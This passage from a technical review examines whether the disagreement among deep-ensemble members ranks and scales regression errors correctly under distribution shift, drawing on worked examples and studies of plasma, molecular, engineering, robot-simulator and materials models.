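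The household's ensemble can meet these conditions on one side of its data but not the other. The data cover temperatures from 0 to 25 °C. Suppose the household heats with a heat pump, which loses efficiency in the cold. At $t$ degrees below zero, true use is $36+t+0.1t^2$ kWh, which curves upwards. Above 25 °C, true use is 16 kWh plus exactly 1 kWh of air conditioning for each degree above 25.

The records contain many days near 0 °C, so the five members learn nearly the same slope there. Below 0 °C, they all start from 36 kWh and add 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 kWh per degree. Very hot days are rare, so the slope at that end depends more on where each member's random initialization left the last bend in its curve. Above 25 °C, the members add 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5 kWh per degree.

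| Day | True use (kWh) | Prediction (kWh) | Absolute error (kWh) | Spread (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 °C | 73.5 | 51 | 22.5 | 0.21 |
| −10 °C | 56 | 46 | 10 | 0.14 |
| −5 °C | 43.5 | 41 | 2.5 | 0.07 |
| 30 °C | 21 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 35 °C | 26 | 27 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 40 °C | 31 | 32.5 | 1.5 | 4.2 |

Every cold day has a larger error and a smaller spread than every hot day. Spearman's correlation between spread and error over the six days is −0.54. The spread reflects how precisely the data determine the slope at the edge of their range, while the error depends on whether the true function continues with that slope beyond it.

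The ranking is perfect within each side, because spread and error both grow with distance from the data. A test on only cold days would therefore give a correlation of 1. Ranking errors well under one shift is thus only weak evidence that an ensemble will rank them well under a mixture of shifts.

Using the total predicted uncertainty instead of the spread doesn't reliably fix this, because the same networks also predict the noise, and they extrapolate that prediction too outside the training data.

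Some networks do not extrapolate in a straight line. Rocha and colleagues discuss earlier experiments by Kang and colleagues in which the predictions of networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images, drifted towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. This constant was close to the best single prediction for the whole training set. Rocha and colleagues therefore limit their claim about diverging errors to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation layers. Ensemble members that drifted this way would still agree, because members trained on the same data have the same best constant.

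### When the spread is wrong only in scale

In one simple model, the ensemble's spread ranks inputs correctly, and only its size is wrong. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) considers linear prediction, $f_w(x)=x^\top w$, with more weights than training examples. The rows of the matrix $X$ are the training inputs, and the noiseless targets are $y=Xw^*$ for some true weights $w^*$. Each member starts from weights $w_0$ drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\alpha$. Gradient descent reduces the squared error in very small steps.

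The gradient of $\tfrac12\|Xw-y\|^2$ is $X^\top(Xw-y)$, which is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Training can therefore move the weights only along directions that occur in the training inputs. Let $P_N$ be the matrix that projects onto all the remaining directions. The starting weights in those directions never change, so training ends at

$$w_\infty=P_Nw_0+X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y.$$

The second term is the same for every member. Only $P_Nw_0$ differs, and it contributes $x^\top P_Nw_0$ to the prediction. Across random starts, the variance of the predictions is therefore

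$$\alpha^2\|P_Nx\|^2.$$

Now compare the exact Bayesian answer. Suppose the true weights were themselves drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation $\tau$. The data determine $w^*$ exactly along the training directions and provide no information about the rest, so the posterior variance of the prediction is

$$\tau^2\|P_Nx\|^2.$$

The spread is $\alpha/\tau$ times the Bayesian standard deviation at every input. Since $\alpha$ is a setting of the training procedure, the spread can be far too large or far too small. But the factor is constant, so the two rank inputs identically, and scalar calibration could correct the size of the spread if labelled data with $\|P_Nx\|$ above zero were available. Young checked the formula on ensembles of 256 linear models with 60 weights and 20 training examples. As $\alpha$ varied about 300-fold, the median relative error of the predicted variance was 1.9%.

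The Bayesian order is right on average over the possible true weights, but it can be wrong for the actual ones. Suppose the household's model has inputs for the number of guests and the number of electric cars, both zero throughout the household's records. Each guest adds 1 kWh and each car adds 10. A large ensemble predicts no effect from either, since the random starting weights average to zero. Three guests then cause an error of 3 kWh with a spread of $3\alpha$, while one car causes an error of 10 kWh with a spread of $\alpha$. The exact posterior gives the same wrong order, because the prior is the same for both weights.

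### When the spread collapses

Young also analyses training that leads every member to the same predictor. This can happen when a network trains on a very large number of small problems, so that it learns how to predict from any new data set. If a single predictor has the lowest expected loss and training finds it, the disagreement between members goes to zero, however much uncertainty remains.

In Young's example, all the training points in a problem have the same input, and each label is a coin flip. At a second input, the label matches a hidden bit with 90% probability, but the training points contain no information about that bit. The best prediction there is 50/50, and every member learns to make it. Knowing the hidden bit would remove 0.368 of the 0.693 nats of uncertainty about the label. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks, and disagreement among the members fell from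 0.231 nats after 10 training steps to 0.00035 nats after 30,000.

In the linear model, the spreads are all wrong by the same factor, so rescaling can correct them. After the collapse, every spread is zero, so rescaling cannot recover the order of the inputs. In practice, the variation that remains comes from unfinished training. Young describes real ensembles as lying between the two cases, with an ensemble trained once on one data set closer to the linear model.

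Each member predicts 50/50, which is correct given what the data contain, so the collapse in spread doesn't make the prediction overconfident. The uncertainty about the hidden bit appears in the term usually read as noise. The total predicted uncertainty therefore still includes it here, but an alarm based on the spread won't go off.

### Members share their assumptions

All members usually have the same architecture, so they also share its *inductive bias*, the assumptions that determine how a network generalises beyond its data. Rocha and colleagues compared two ensembles with different biases on a function that depends only on the distance $r$ from the origin, $g(r)=r^{-2}$. One ensemble computed $r$ exactly from the coordinates and learned only $g$, so rotating an input could not change its prediction. The other, a generic ensemble, had to learn the whole function from the coordinates.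 They tested both at angles and at radii absent from the training data.

The rotation-invariant ensemble was as accurate at unseen angles as on familiar inputs, with an error of 0.046 compared with 0.049. Its ratio of disagreement to error was also similar, at 1.85 compared with 1.78. At unseen radii, its error was 4.88, twice the generic ensemble's 2.42, and its disagreement was not a reliable warning. The generic ensemble's disagreement at those radii was only 0.09 times its error, which Rocha and colleagues attribute to its ReLU members all continuing in the same direction.

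An assumption built into all the members makes them agree on an input whether or not the assumption holds there. The invariant ensemble's agreement at new angles was justified because rotation has no effect on the target. The members' outputs aren't enough to distinguish this agreement from the generic ensemble's agreement at new radii, so one has to know how the architecture handles each kind of change.

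In a second experiment, six networks trained on 1,200 points of $\sin(x^2+y^2)$ with radii between 1 and 2.2, then predicted at radii up to 4. Because the function repeats, anyone who had worked out the formula could infer 56% of the new values from the training region. The ensemble disagreed *more* on those inputs (0.78) than on the rest (0.57), and Rocha and colleagues conclude that disagreement ranks the queries backwards. That is true if the aim is to find inputs whose answers the data determine, but not if the aim is to rank inputs by error, because the ensemble's error was also slightly higher on the inferable inputs (4.43 compared with 4.21). The clearer failure is that the disagreement was only a small fraction of the error in both groups.

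### Does disagreement add anything to the members' own uncertainty?

For years the usual explanation of why deep ensembles detect unfamiliar inputs was that their members agree on familiar data and scatter elsewhere. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested this for image classifiers. They measured the uncertainty of a set of class probabilities $p_i$ by $1-\sum_i p_i^2$, which is zero if one class has all the probability. With this measure, the ensemble's uncertainty splits exactly into two parts:

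$$\text{ensemble uncertainty}=\text{variance between members}+\text{average uncertainty of single members}.$$

For example, suppose two members give a photograph probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 for "cat" and the rest for "dog". Their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. Their averaged prediction, 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", has an uncertainty of 0.42. The difference, 0.08, is the variance of the members' probabilities summed over both classes.

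If variance between members were a separate signal of novelty, it should be higher for unfamiliar photographs than for familiar ones with the same average single-member uncertainty. Abe and colleagues made this comparison with ten five-member ensembles trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and three trained on the larger ImageNet. For unfamiliar data, they used newly collected versions of the test sets, photographs of the same classes from another source, and digitally corrupted images.

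The members' predictions varied more on the unfamiliar photographs overall. With single-member uncertainty held fixed, the difference was at most a few percentage points or was not statistically significant. The members disagreed more on unfamiliar photographs because each was less certain about them.

The ensembles' disagreement added little to the information in their members' own probabilities, though ensembles may still detect novelty well. Abe and colleagues did not test regression, and the result may not carry over to it. A regression member predicts its mean and its noise as separate outputs, so the members' means can spread apart without any change in the predicted noise.

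Abe and colleagues suggested that disagreement measures something else, namely how much a bigger model would improve the prediction. In regression, the members' average squared error satisfies

$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M\bigl(\mu_m(x)-y(x)\bigr)^2=\bigl(\mu_*(x)-y(x)\bigr)^2+\text{spread}^2.$$

The squared spread equals the amount by which averaging the members' predictions reduces the squared error. At −10 °C in the household example, the members' squared errors average 100.02 and the ensemble's squared error is 100, so the squared spread is only 0.02. This small spread correctly shows that averaging helped very little, but it doesn't measure the squared error of 100 that remains.

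A similar identity holds for classifiers. To test whether averaging several networks has a similar effect to enlarging one, Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single network four times as wide. The two had almost the same average error. They also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same photographs, and their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar data and 0.76 on a newly collected test set.

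Later theory supports this interpretation. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) analyses *random-feature regressors*, which resemble networks with a fixed random first layer and a trained last one. If each member has more features than there are training points, the average of infinitely many members equals a single infinitely wide model. The variance between members is then the expected squared difference between a member and that model, so it measures the effect of adding capacity and doesn't include any error the infinitely wide model makes.

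Dern and colleagues also explain why ensemble variance had often looked better than this in theory. If the random features are Gaussian, the variance is proportional to that of a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian method for regression. This is the same kind of result as Young's constant factor. With more realistic features, the proportionality generally fails, so a constant factor may no longer correct the spread. The linear model's purely scalar error is therefore a special case that we shouldn't expect from real networks.

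### Larger models can disagree less

If the spread measures the distance to a much wider model, it should shrink as the members get wider. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, calls this shrinking *epistemic uncertainty collapse* and begins with a case where the cause is known, an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles. Each member's prediction is the average over its own ensemble. As these inner ensembles grow, their averages converge, and the disagreement between them goes to zero.

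In regression this is again an error of scale. If single networks have variance $v(x)$ at input $x$, averages of $K$ networks have variance $v(x)/K$. Since $K$ is the same for every input, ranking the inputs by either variance gives the same order.

Kirsch divided 24 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of increasing size and used the disagreement between groups to detect photographs of house numbers. The AUROC fell slowly as the groups grew. Some of that fall may be due to noise, because larger groups also meant fewer groups, down to two groups of 12, and variance estimates from few values are noisy. For Gaussian predictions from $M$ members, the relative standard deviation of the variance estimate is $\sqrt{2/(M-1)}$, which is 29% for 24 members, 71% for the usual five and 141% for two. With five members, even an ensemble with no common error would often misorder inputs with similar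 true variances.

Kirsch then trained ensembles of ten small networks of various widths on handwritten digits. As width increased, accuracy barely changed, but disagreement fell on digits, ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing. The AUROC for telling clothing from digits still improved slightly. Kirsch cites an earlier study by Fellaji and Pennerath that found the same fall in disagreement, but with significantly worse detection on CIFAR-10. Disagreement can therefore shrink with or without a worse ranking of inputs.

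Kirsch suggests that the collapse happens because a wide network already acts as an ensemble, averaging over many different parts. To test this, Kirsch searched one wide digit classifier for ten subnetworks that used different weights and still classified well. These subnetworks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width, but their combined prediction was worse than the original network's at detecting clothing. Kirsch says the experiment is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't establish the cause of the collapse.

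### Members that share most of their weights

Training and running five separate networks is expensive, so many cheaper methods let the members share weights, as does the robot simulator in the next section. *BatchEnsemble* gives all members one weight matrix $W$ per layer. Member $i$ has two vectors of its own, $r_i$ and $s_i$, and uses the matrix

$$W_i=W\circ r_is_i^\top,$$

where $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. The vectors rescale the inputs and outputs of the shared layer. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four separate members need 1,048,576 weights, and BatchEnsemble needs 266,240, only 1.6% more than a single network.

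In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) compared BatchEnsemble with a deep ensemble and a single network, all using ResNet-18 and trained on CIFAR-10. They measured disagreement as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. They averaged their results over five repetitions.

| | Single network | BatchEnsemble | Deep ensemble |
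|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, familiar photographs | – | 0.002 | 0.037 |
| Disagreement, heavily corrupted photographs | – | 0.008 | 0.176 |
| Disagreement, house numbers | – | 0.010 | 0.277 |
| Accuracy, heavily corrupted photographs | 55.8% | 54.7% | 57.5% |
| AUROC, house numbers against familiar photographs | 0.893 | 0.888 | 0.924 |

BatchEnsemble's accuracy fell from 94% to 55% on corrupted photographs, yet its members still barely disagreed. Disagreement rose fivefold from familiar photographs to house numbers, so its low values alone would not prove a bad ranking. But the ensemble's AUROC for detecting novel inputs was no better than a single network's, so the extra members did not measurably help.

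In a smaller test on handwritten digits, the members' predictions almost always matched and their weights pointed in almost the same direction. Zamyatin and colleagues suggest that the restricted form of $W_i$ causes this. They prove that the weights BatchEnsemble can reach have measure zero among those available to separate networks, so randomly chosen separate weights would almost never be among them. The measured similarity is stronger evidence than this proof, which doesn't show that the members must be similar. A line has zero area in a plane but still contains points that are far apart.

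Zamyatin and colleagues got worse results than the original BatchEnsemble paper, which used larger networks and longer training. They attribute much of the difference to that extra capacity and leave larger networks and regression to future work.

### The Bayesian reading

Bayesian inference starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible models, and updates it on the data to get a *posterior*. It then averages the predictions of all the models, weighted by their posterior probability. Many researchers interpret a deep ensemble as an approximation to this average, which would justify using the spread of its members' predictions to measure what the data leave unknown.

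*Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) gives the usual argument that minimising squared error plus a penalty on large weights is equivalent to finding a model with the highest posterior probability, given Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior. Training from several random starts produces several such models, and the ensemble puts all its probability on them. The paper adds that random starts don't always yield different functions, in which case the ensemble's diversity collapses.

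Abe and colleagues object that the members don't behave like samples from a true posterior. In their check, exact Bayesian inference gave a higher variance on unfamiliar inputs even with the noise held fixed, but their deep ensembles did not. In Young's linear model, the members do match the posterior if their starting weights have the same distribution as the prior, so that $\alpha=\tau$. But practitioners normally choose the starting weights to make training work well, without regard to any prior.

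*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) defends the Bayesian reading in a different form, using *empirical Bayes*, in which the prior comes from the data. If any prior is allowed, the prior that makes the training data most probable puts all its weight on the models that fit those data best. These models fit equally well, so updating on the data leaves the prior unchanged. An ensemble whose members all reach the best possible fit is therefore an exact Bayesian average, with a prior concentrated on its own members.

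However, the theorem guarantees nothing about the spread. It holds for every distribution over the best-fitting models, including one that puts all its probability on a single network and so has no spread. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues describe the prior as particularly strong. If the household's five members all fit the records from 0 to 25 °C as well as possible, their average is exactly Bayesian in this sense, under a prior that gives zero probability to any model in which electricity use curves upwards below 0 °C.

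## Measurements of coverage and ranking under shift

Experiments on shifted data have found that some models keep coverage near its nominal level but rank inputs poorly. Others rank their errors well but have intervals that are far too narrow.

### From classifiers to regression

The early evidence comes mainly from classifiers. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained classifiers on clean data and tested them on increasingly corrupted images, among other shifts. Good calibration on clean data did not guarantee it on corrupted data. Temperature scaling fitted on clean data improved calibration on clean data but lost much of its benefit as the corruption grew. Deep ensembles were among the most reliable methods. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2020), in *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, measured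 coverage in both regression and classification. Some methods reached nominal coverage on in-distribution data but lost it under shift.

Later comparisons in regression often left out distribution shift. Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2023), in *Valid Prediction Intervals for Regression Problems*, compared four classes of interval methods and found that conformal calibration restored nominal coverage. They split their data at random, which makes calibration and test data exchangeable, so they did not test what happens when exchangeability fails. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), who review this literature in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, know of no earlier study that compares the main families of methods in engineering regression as a physically meaningful shift grows more severe.

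Most of the experiments below date from the second half of 2026, and most concern a single application.

### Coverage near nominal, ranking weak

Unusually, Vakhshouri fixed the plasma study's hypotheses and pass criteria before any results existed. The data are 38,879 simulated plasmas, and the target is the growth rate of each plasma's fastest-growing instability, which ranges from 0 to 0.59. The shift variable is triangularity, which measures how D-shaped the plasma's cross-section is. For the main shift test, Vakhshouri trained and calibrated a five-member ensemble on the 70% of plasmas with the lowest triangularity and tested it on the other 11,664.

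On a random split, 90% intervals of ±0.016 covered 89.9% of the true values. In the shift test, coverage was 90.1% on held-out plasmas with familiar shapes and 85.3% on the new shapes, while the mean absolute error rose from 0.0083 to 0.0106. Vakhshouri had predicted coverage below 85%, so the shift was milder than expected.

These intervals have the same width for every plasma, so the ensemble's spread has no effect on their coverage, which falls only because the errors grow. Vakhshouri also tested three versions of another network design, and across the four ensembles, coverage was lower where the error grew more. Average error on the new shapes was 7%, 13%, 20% and 36% higher than on a random split, and coverage was 88.0%, 87.0%, 86.1% and 85.3% respectively. The most accurate ensemble had the lowest coverage because its narrow intervals left the least room for the extra error.

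Vakhshouri instead used the spread to trigger an alarm, and compared it with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the centre of the training data relative to how much the data vary in that direction. Each alarm goes off when its measure exceeds the 99th percentile for familiar plasmas, so about 1% of familiar plasmas trigger it.

| | Spread | Input distance |
|---|---|---|
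| AUROC for detecting new shapes | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Share of new shapes flagged | 2% | 22% |

The spread is a weak detector of new shapes but is much better at ranking the ensemble's mistakes on them. In the unplanned analysis mentioned earlier, it separated predictions whose intervals missed the true value from the rest with an AUROC of 0.86, and 92% of the plasmas it flagged were misses.

Even so, the alarm detects only about one in eight of the misses, the shapes that fall outside their intervals. About 14.7% of the new shapes are misses. The alarm flags 2% of the new shapes, and 92% of those are misses, so the detected misses make up about 1.8% of the new shapes. The AUROC doesn't show this because it summarises performance across all thresholds, while the alarm uses one threshold chosen on familiar plasmas.

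Sending every plasma flagged by either alarm to the slow physics code removes 22.7% of the plasmas with new shapes and leaves 92.5% coverage on the rest. Based on these figures, the two alarms together catch about 60% of the misses. The distance alarm catches most of these, although a plasma it flags is much less likely to be a miss than one flagged by the other alarm.

The distance alarm did worse on real machines. In the earlier test on six real plasmas, the spread separated the familiar devices from the new ones, but the distance alarm flagged all six. The training data there contained essentially one plasma geometry, so even the three plasmas used to fine-tune the model looked distant. In a separate check, a plasma from the DIII-D device had every global quantity, such as current and field strength, inside the training range, so a range check on those quantities would have missed it.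 The ensemble's spread was 0.053, above its threshold of 0.030, because the plasma's pressure profile was more peaked than those in the training data.

### A correlation that came from an unfinished network

An earlier version of the plasma study reported a rank correlation of 0.69 between spread and error on familiar data. Vakhshouri withdrew the figure after finding that one member had not finished training when the ensemble was scored. With all members fully trained, the correlation was about zero.

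A simple calculation shows how one unfinished member can produce such a correlation. Suppose four of the five members predict the true value exactly and the fifth is off by $\delta$. The ensemble's average is then off by $\delta/5$. Four members lie $\delta/5$ from that average and the fifth lies $4\delta/5$ from it, so the spread is

$$\sqrt{\frac{4(\delta/5)^2+(4\delta/5)^2}{5}}=0.4\,|\delta|.$$

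The spread is exactly twice the error on every input, so their Spearman correlation is 1. The unfinished member causes both the disagreement and the error. Once it is trained as fully as the others, the remaining error is mostly shared by all members, and the spread doesn't measure shared error.

The near-zero correlation is weak evidence against the ensemble. Vakhshouri reports that errors on familiar data are nearly uniform in size, so the ceiling on error ranking described earlier is very low.

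### What a molecular model abstains on

In *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, Srivastava and Kassetty (2026) separated coverage from ranking more directly by keeping the fitted models and test molecules fixed and changing only the calibration set. They used boosted decision trees, so the study tests the general argument rather than deep ensembles in particular.

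Srivastava and Kassetty's main task was to predict *lipophilicity*, or how strongly a molecule prefers fat to water, for 4,200 molecules. They grouped the molecules by *scaffold*, the core of rings and the links between them, and put the largest groups into a pool holding 70% of the molecules. Each of the remaining 1,260 molecules had a scaffold that occurred nowhere else in the data. They trained the models on 2,499 molecules from the pool and tested them on 832 molecules with new scaffolds. They repeated this 18 times with different random draws within the same scaffold split.

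The intervals came from *conformalized quantile regression*. Two models predict the 5% and 95% quantiles of the target, $q_{\text{lo}}(x)$ and $q_{\text{hi}}(x)$. The calibration set then supplies one number $Q$, which moves both ends of the interval outwards:

$$\bigl[q_{\text{lo}}(x)-Q,\; q_{\text{hi}}(x)+Q\bigr].$$

Every interval widens by $2Q$. Adding the same amount to every width keeps the molecules in the same order, as does multiplying every width by the same positive factor.

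| Calibration set | Coverage (nominal 90%) | Mean interval width |
|---|---|---|
| 441 molecules with training scaffolds | 84.1% | 2.67 |
| 428 molecules with new scaffolds | 90.4% | 3.08 |

The conformal correction improved coverage by 6 points but left the ranking unchanged. In every repetition, abstaining on the widest 20% of intervals removed the same molecules with and without the correction. The ranking was also weak, with a Spearman correlation of only 0.16 between interval width and error. Calibrating on new scaffolds restored nominal coverage, but it required 428 labelled molecules with such scaffolds and did not help identify the bad predictions.

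The interval widths do not mainly track error, and Srivastava and Kassetty compared two other properties they might track. A molecule's *novelty* is one minus its similarity to the closest training molecule. Its *local label variance* is the variance of the measured values among its ten most similar training molecules. Width had a correlation of 0.31 with local label variance and 0.18 with novelty. The correlation with novelty fell to 0.07 when local label variance was held fixed, while the correlation with local label variance fell only to 0.25 when novelty was held fixed.

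The model gives wide intervals mainly where similar training molecules had very different values. On lipophilicity, however, its error correlated more strongly with novelty (0.22) than with this local label variance (0.16). The two measures are hard to separate completely, because a novel molecule's nearest neighbours are less similar to it and so tend to vary more. The correlation between novelty and local label variance was 0.43.

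This tendency can also help, as it did in a second task, predicting whether a molecule crosses the blood-brain barrier. The abstention score there is practically the variance across three models trained on resampled data. The score again correlated much more with local label variance (0.53) than with novelty (0.16), but in this task the errors did too (0.26 and 0.04). Among the 10% of molecules with the highest scores, the error rate was 4.8 times the average. New scaffolds did not make this task harder. Coverage stayed above 90% whichever calibration set was used, and the model's probabilities were more accurate on the new scaffolds than on a random split.

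Ranking by uncertainty also did not help in choosing which molecules to test. Suppose a laboratory can test 124 of the 832 molecules and wants those with high lipophilicity. Choosing the highest predictions gave a hit rate of 61.5%, compared with 21.8% for molecules chosen at random. Removing the 20% of molecules with the widest intervals before choosing lowered the hit rate to 59.1%, and removing those with the highest ensemble variance lowered it to 59.0%. In an exploratory sweep over 20 combinations of budget and abstention rate, neither filter was ever significantly better than using the predictions alone. Filtering by novelty helped in three combinations with small budgets and hurt in ten others.

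Conformal methods can also decide how many molecules to select while limiting the expected share of false hits. With a limit of 20%, the share of false hits was 30.3% after calibration on training scaffolds and 16.5% after calibration on new scaffolds. The procedure selected mostly the same molecules as a ranking by prediction, so calibration again affected the guarantee on false hits much more than the order of the molecules.

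The study's main limitation is its weak measure of disagreement, which uses only three tree ensembles. Srivastava and Kassetty trained them on resampled data because changing the random seed alone produced almost no variance. They note that a deep ensemble could behave differently.

### Ranking sound, coverage poor

Lawal and colleagues found the opposite failure in deep ensembles. They compared 12 methods on seven engineering data sets under an ordinary random split, a *soft shift* and a *hard shift*. In the soft shift, the test data are weighted towards one end of the shift variable's range but overlap the training data. In five data sets, the hard shift tests the model outside its training range, on concrete older than 28 days, buildings with more glazing, a power plant on its hottest days, and a yacht and a naval ship at higher speeds. In the other two, the hard shift changes the relation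 between inputs and target. A turbofan engine develops a new kind of fault, and an air-quality sensor calibrated from spring to autumn is used through the winter.

The deep ensemble has five members with two hidden ReLU layers each. Lawal and colleagues tuned it on familiar data only, repeated each experiment with five random seeds and did not rescale its uncertainties. Its 95% intervals performed as follows, averaged over the seven data sets:

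| | Random split | Soft shift | Hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage (nominal 95%) | 96% | 91% | 60% |

Under soft shift, coverage was only 81% in the worst subgroup of each data set. Under hard shift, the ensemble's typical error rose from 5% of the target's range to 36%. Its intervals averaged 41% of the range in width, so they extended only about 20% of the range to either side of the prediction.

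Under hard shift, the ensembles' interval widths still correlated with absolute error, with a median Spearman correlation of 0.65 across the data sets. The median was 0.22 to 0.23 for tree-based quantile methods and about zero for constant-width intervals. Lawal and colleagues conclude that ensembles rank risk correctly but underestimate its scale.

That conclusion is too strong for some of the data sets. The mean correlation was 0.52, so the seven values add up to about 3.6. At least four are 0.65 or higher and account for at least 2.6 of that total. The other three therefore average about 0.35 at most, so the ranking was much less useful on those data sets.

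The design also makes ranking easier than it might be in practice. Five of the seven hard shifts move in one direction along one variable, as if the household example had only cold days and no hot ones. Lawal and colleagues measured the correlation separately for each shift, so their result doesn't cover mixtures of shifts.

No other method fixed coverage while returning a finite interval for every input. Mean coverage under hard shift ranged from 40% to 75% across the 11 methods that always return a finite interval. The best was a Gaussian process with a conformal factor, whose intervals had an average width of 67% of the target's range. (Weighted conformal prediction mostly did not return a finite interval, as the section on recalibration discusses.) The 11 methods averaged 46% coverage on the five extrapolation data sets and 81% on the two with a changed relation. Across methods and data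 sets, coverage fell most where prediction error had grown most, with a correlation of 0.74, which agrees with the pattern in the plasma study.

Lawal and colleagues point out that rescaling the ensemble's intervals by a factor fitted on errors from the new conditions could restore coverage without changing the ranking. They did not test whether a factor fitted on familiar data would restore coverage. Such a factor would probably change little, because coverage on familiar data was already 96% and the factor would be close to 1 on average.

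### Errors that build up in a robot simulator

The largest gap between ranking and coverage comes from a learned simulator for a four-legged robot. The simulator predicts the robot's next state, including its speed and joint angles, 50 times a second, and uses each prediction as the input for the next step. A run of such predictions is a *rollout*. The simulator's developers train walking policies inside it and subtract the disagreement among the ensemble's members from the reward, which discourages a policy from visiting states where the simulator may be wrong.

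Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested the released simulator on 20 non-overlapping trajectories from ten recorded episodes. The shift differs from those in the other studies because it comes from the simulator's own errors, which build up over the rollout and move its inputs away from real recorded states. The robot and its gait stay the same.

Singh measured one-sigma coverage, the share of errors no larger than the spread, which is 68% for calibrated Gaussian uncertainties. The simulator's coverage was 16% at one step and 4.6% over 100 steps (two seconds of movement). For coverage to reach 68%, the spread would have to be 6.6 times as large at one step, 31 times as large over 100 steps and 42 times as large over 368 steps.

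The shortfall at one step isn't caused by shift, because the input there is a real recorded state. One reason for it is that the five members share a recurrent trunk and 89% of their parameters, so an error in the trunk affects them all. The members' own noise estimates don't make up for the shortfall, because the training loss pushes them towards zero, as explained in a later section.

The gap then widens because the released code feeds the average prediction to every member after each step. The members therefore start each step from the same state, and their spread reflects only one step of disagreement even when the error has built up over 100 steps. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%, which is still less than half the target.

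Using separate networks raised coverage further. Singh trained new ensembles, holding out each of the ten episodes in turn, and again let each member follow its own predictions. Coverage over 100 steps was 42% for five members with a shared trunk and 48% for three independent members.

### How much of the 0.90 correlation comes from time

Despite this coverage, Spearman's correlation between spread and error was 0.90 over 100 steps, pooled across all trajectories and steps. Errors tend to grow along a rollout, so anything else that grows with time will also correlate with them.

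An invented example shows how misleading a pooled correlation can be. Two rollouts have these errors and spreads at three steps:

| Step | Error, rollout A | Error, rollout B | Spread, rollout A | Spread, rollout B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 12 | 11 |
| 3 | 100 | 200 | 102 | 101 |

At every step, the rollout with the larger error has the smaller spread. But when all six points are pooled, each point's rank by error differs from its rank by spread by only one place, so the pooled Spearman correlation is $1-6\cdot 6/(6\cdot 35)=0.83$.

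Singh tested whether the spread ranks errors better than the step number, which requires no ensemble. It did from eight steps onwards, and at all four horizons tested in newly trained ensembles on episodes outside their training data. In a follow-up, *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), Singh held both the rollout and the step fixed. The remaining correlation between spread and error was 0.42, with a 95% interval from 0.32 to 0.58. The spread therefore contains information about error beyond the passage of time, but it ranks errors only moderately well.

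A single factor cannot correct the scale, because the required factor grows with the length of the rollout. Singh fitted a separate factor for each length on nine episodes and tested it on the tenth. This brought one-sigma coverage close to 68% for the released simulator. Two-sigma coverage over 100 steps was still 84% instead of 95%, because very large errors were more common than in a Gaussian. On episodes that newly trained models had not seen, the factors worked in only 72 of 180 checks, although average coverage over 100 steps was 67%.

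The weight on the penalty could correct a spread that is wrong by a constant factor, but no single weight can correct a factor that grows from 6.6 to 31. Singh also trained policies in other simulators whose members disagreed more, and the same penalty led those policies to end their simulated episodes immediately.

The released simulator's developers did not record which data they trained it on, so the test episodes may have been in its training data. Its figures also cover only one robot with one gait on flat ground.

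### Three more tests of the pattern

A second fusion study found a milder version of good ranking with low coverage. In *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction*, Kumar, Clauser and colleagues (2026) trained a five-member ensemble to predict how fast a plasma drifts up or down out of control. The training data combined experiments on the Alcator C-Mod device with simulated plasmas for another device, SPARC. Without rescaling, the 90% intervals covered 89.2% of the C-Mod test cases, 86.8% of the SPARC cases and 81.4% of the most extreme SPARC cases.

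Errors rose steadily with the spread, from an average of 3.1 per second in the quarter of cases with the smallest spread to 18.3 in the quarter with the largest. Kumar and colleagues don't report a rank correlation between spread and error. Pooling may again exaggerate the result, since SPARC cases had both larger errors and wider intervals.

They also trained an ensemble on C-Mod alone and tested it on SPARC plasmas similar to C-Mod's. The average error was 2.3 times what it was with joint training, and the average spread was 3.2 times as large. The ratio of average error to average spread fell from 1.07 to 0.77, close to the 0.80 expected from calibrated Gaussian uncertainties. Spread can therefore grow as much as error under a shift, at least on average.

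In *When Active Learning Fails*, Dale, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ranking through *active learning*, where a model chooses which new examples to label and train on. They trained ensembles to predict properties of materials, leaving out every material that contained either iron or fluorine. Leaving out iron was a mild shift. Errors in formation energy were less than twice as large on iron compounds as on familiar materials, but about 30 times as large on fluorine compounds.

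Compounds from the missing group were then selected by highest ensemble uncertainty. For the formation energy of fluorine compounds, this did no better than random choice until a fifth of the available compounds had been added. For their band gap, it never beat random choice. With iron compounds, it was slightly better on average, but the difference was within the variation between runs. Linearly rescaling the uncertainties gave nearly the same results, as expected, because rescaling preserves their order.

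This is only indirect evidence about error ranking, because the compounds with the largest errors may resemble each other. Labelling all of them may therefore improve a model less than labelling a varied random sample.

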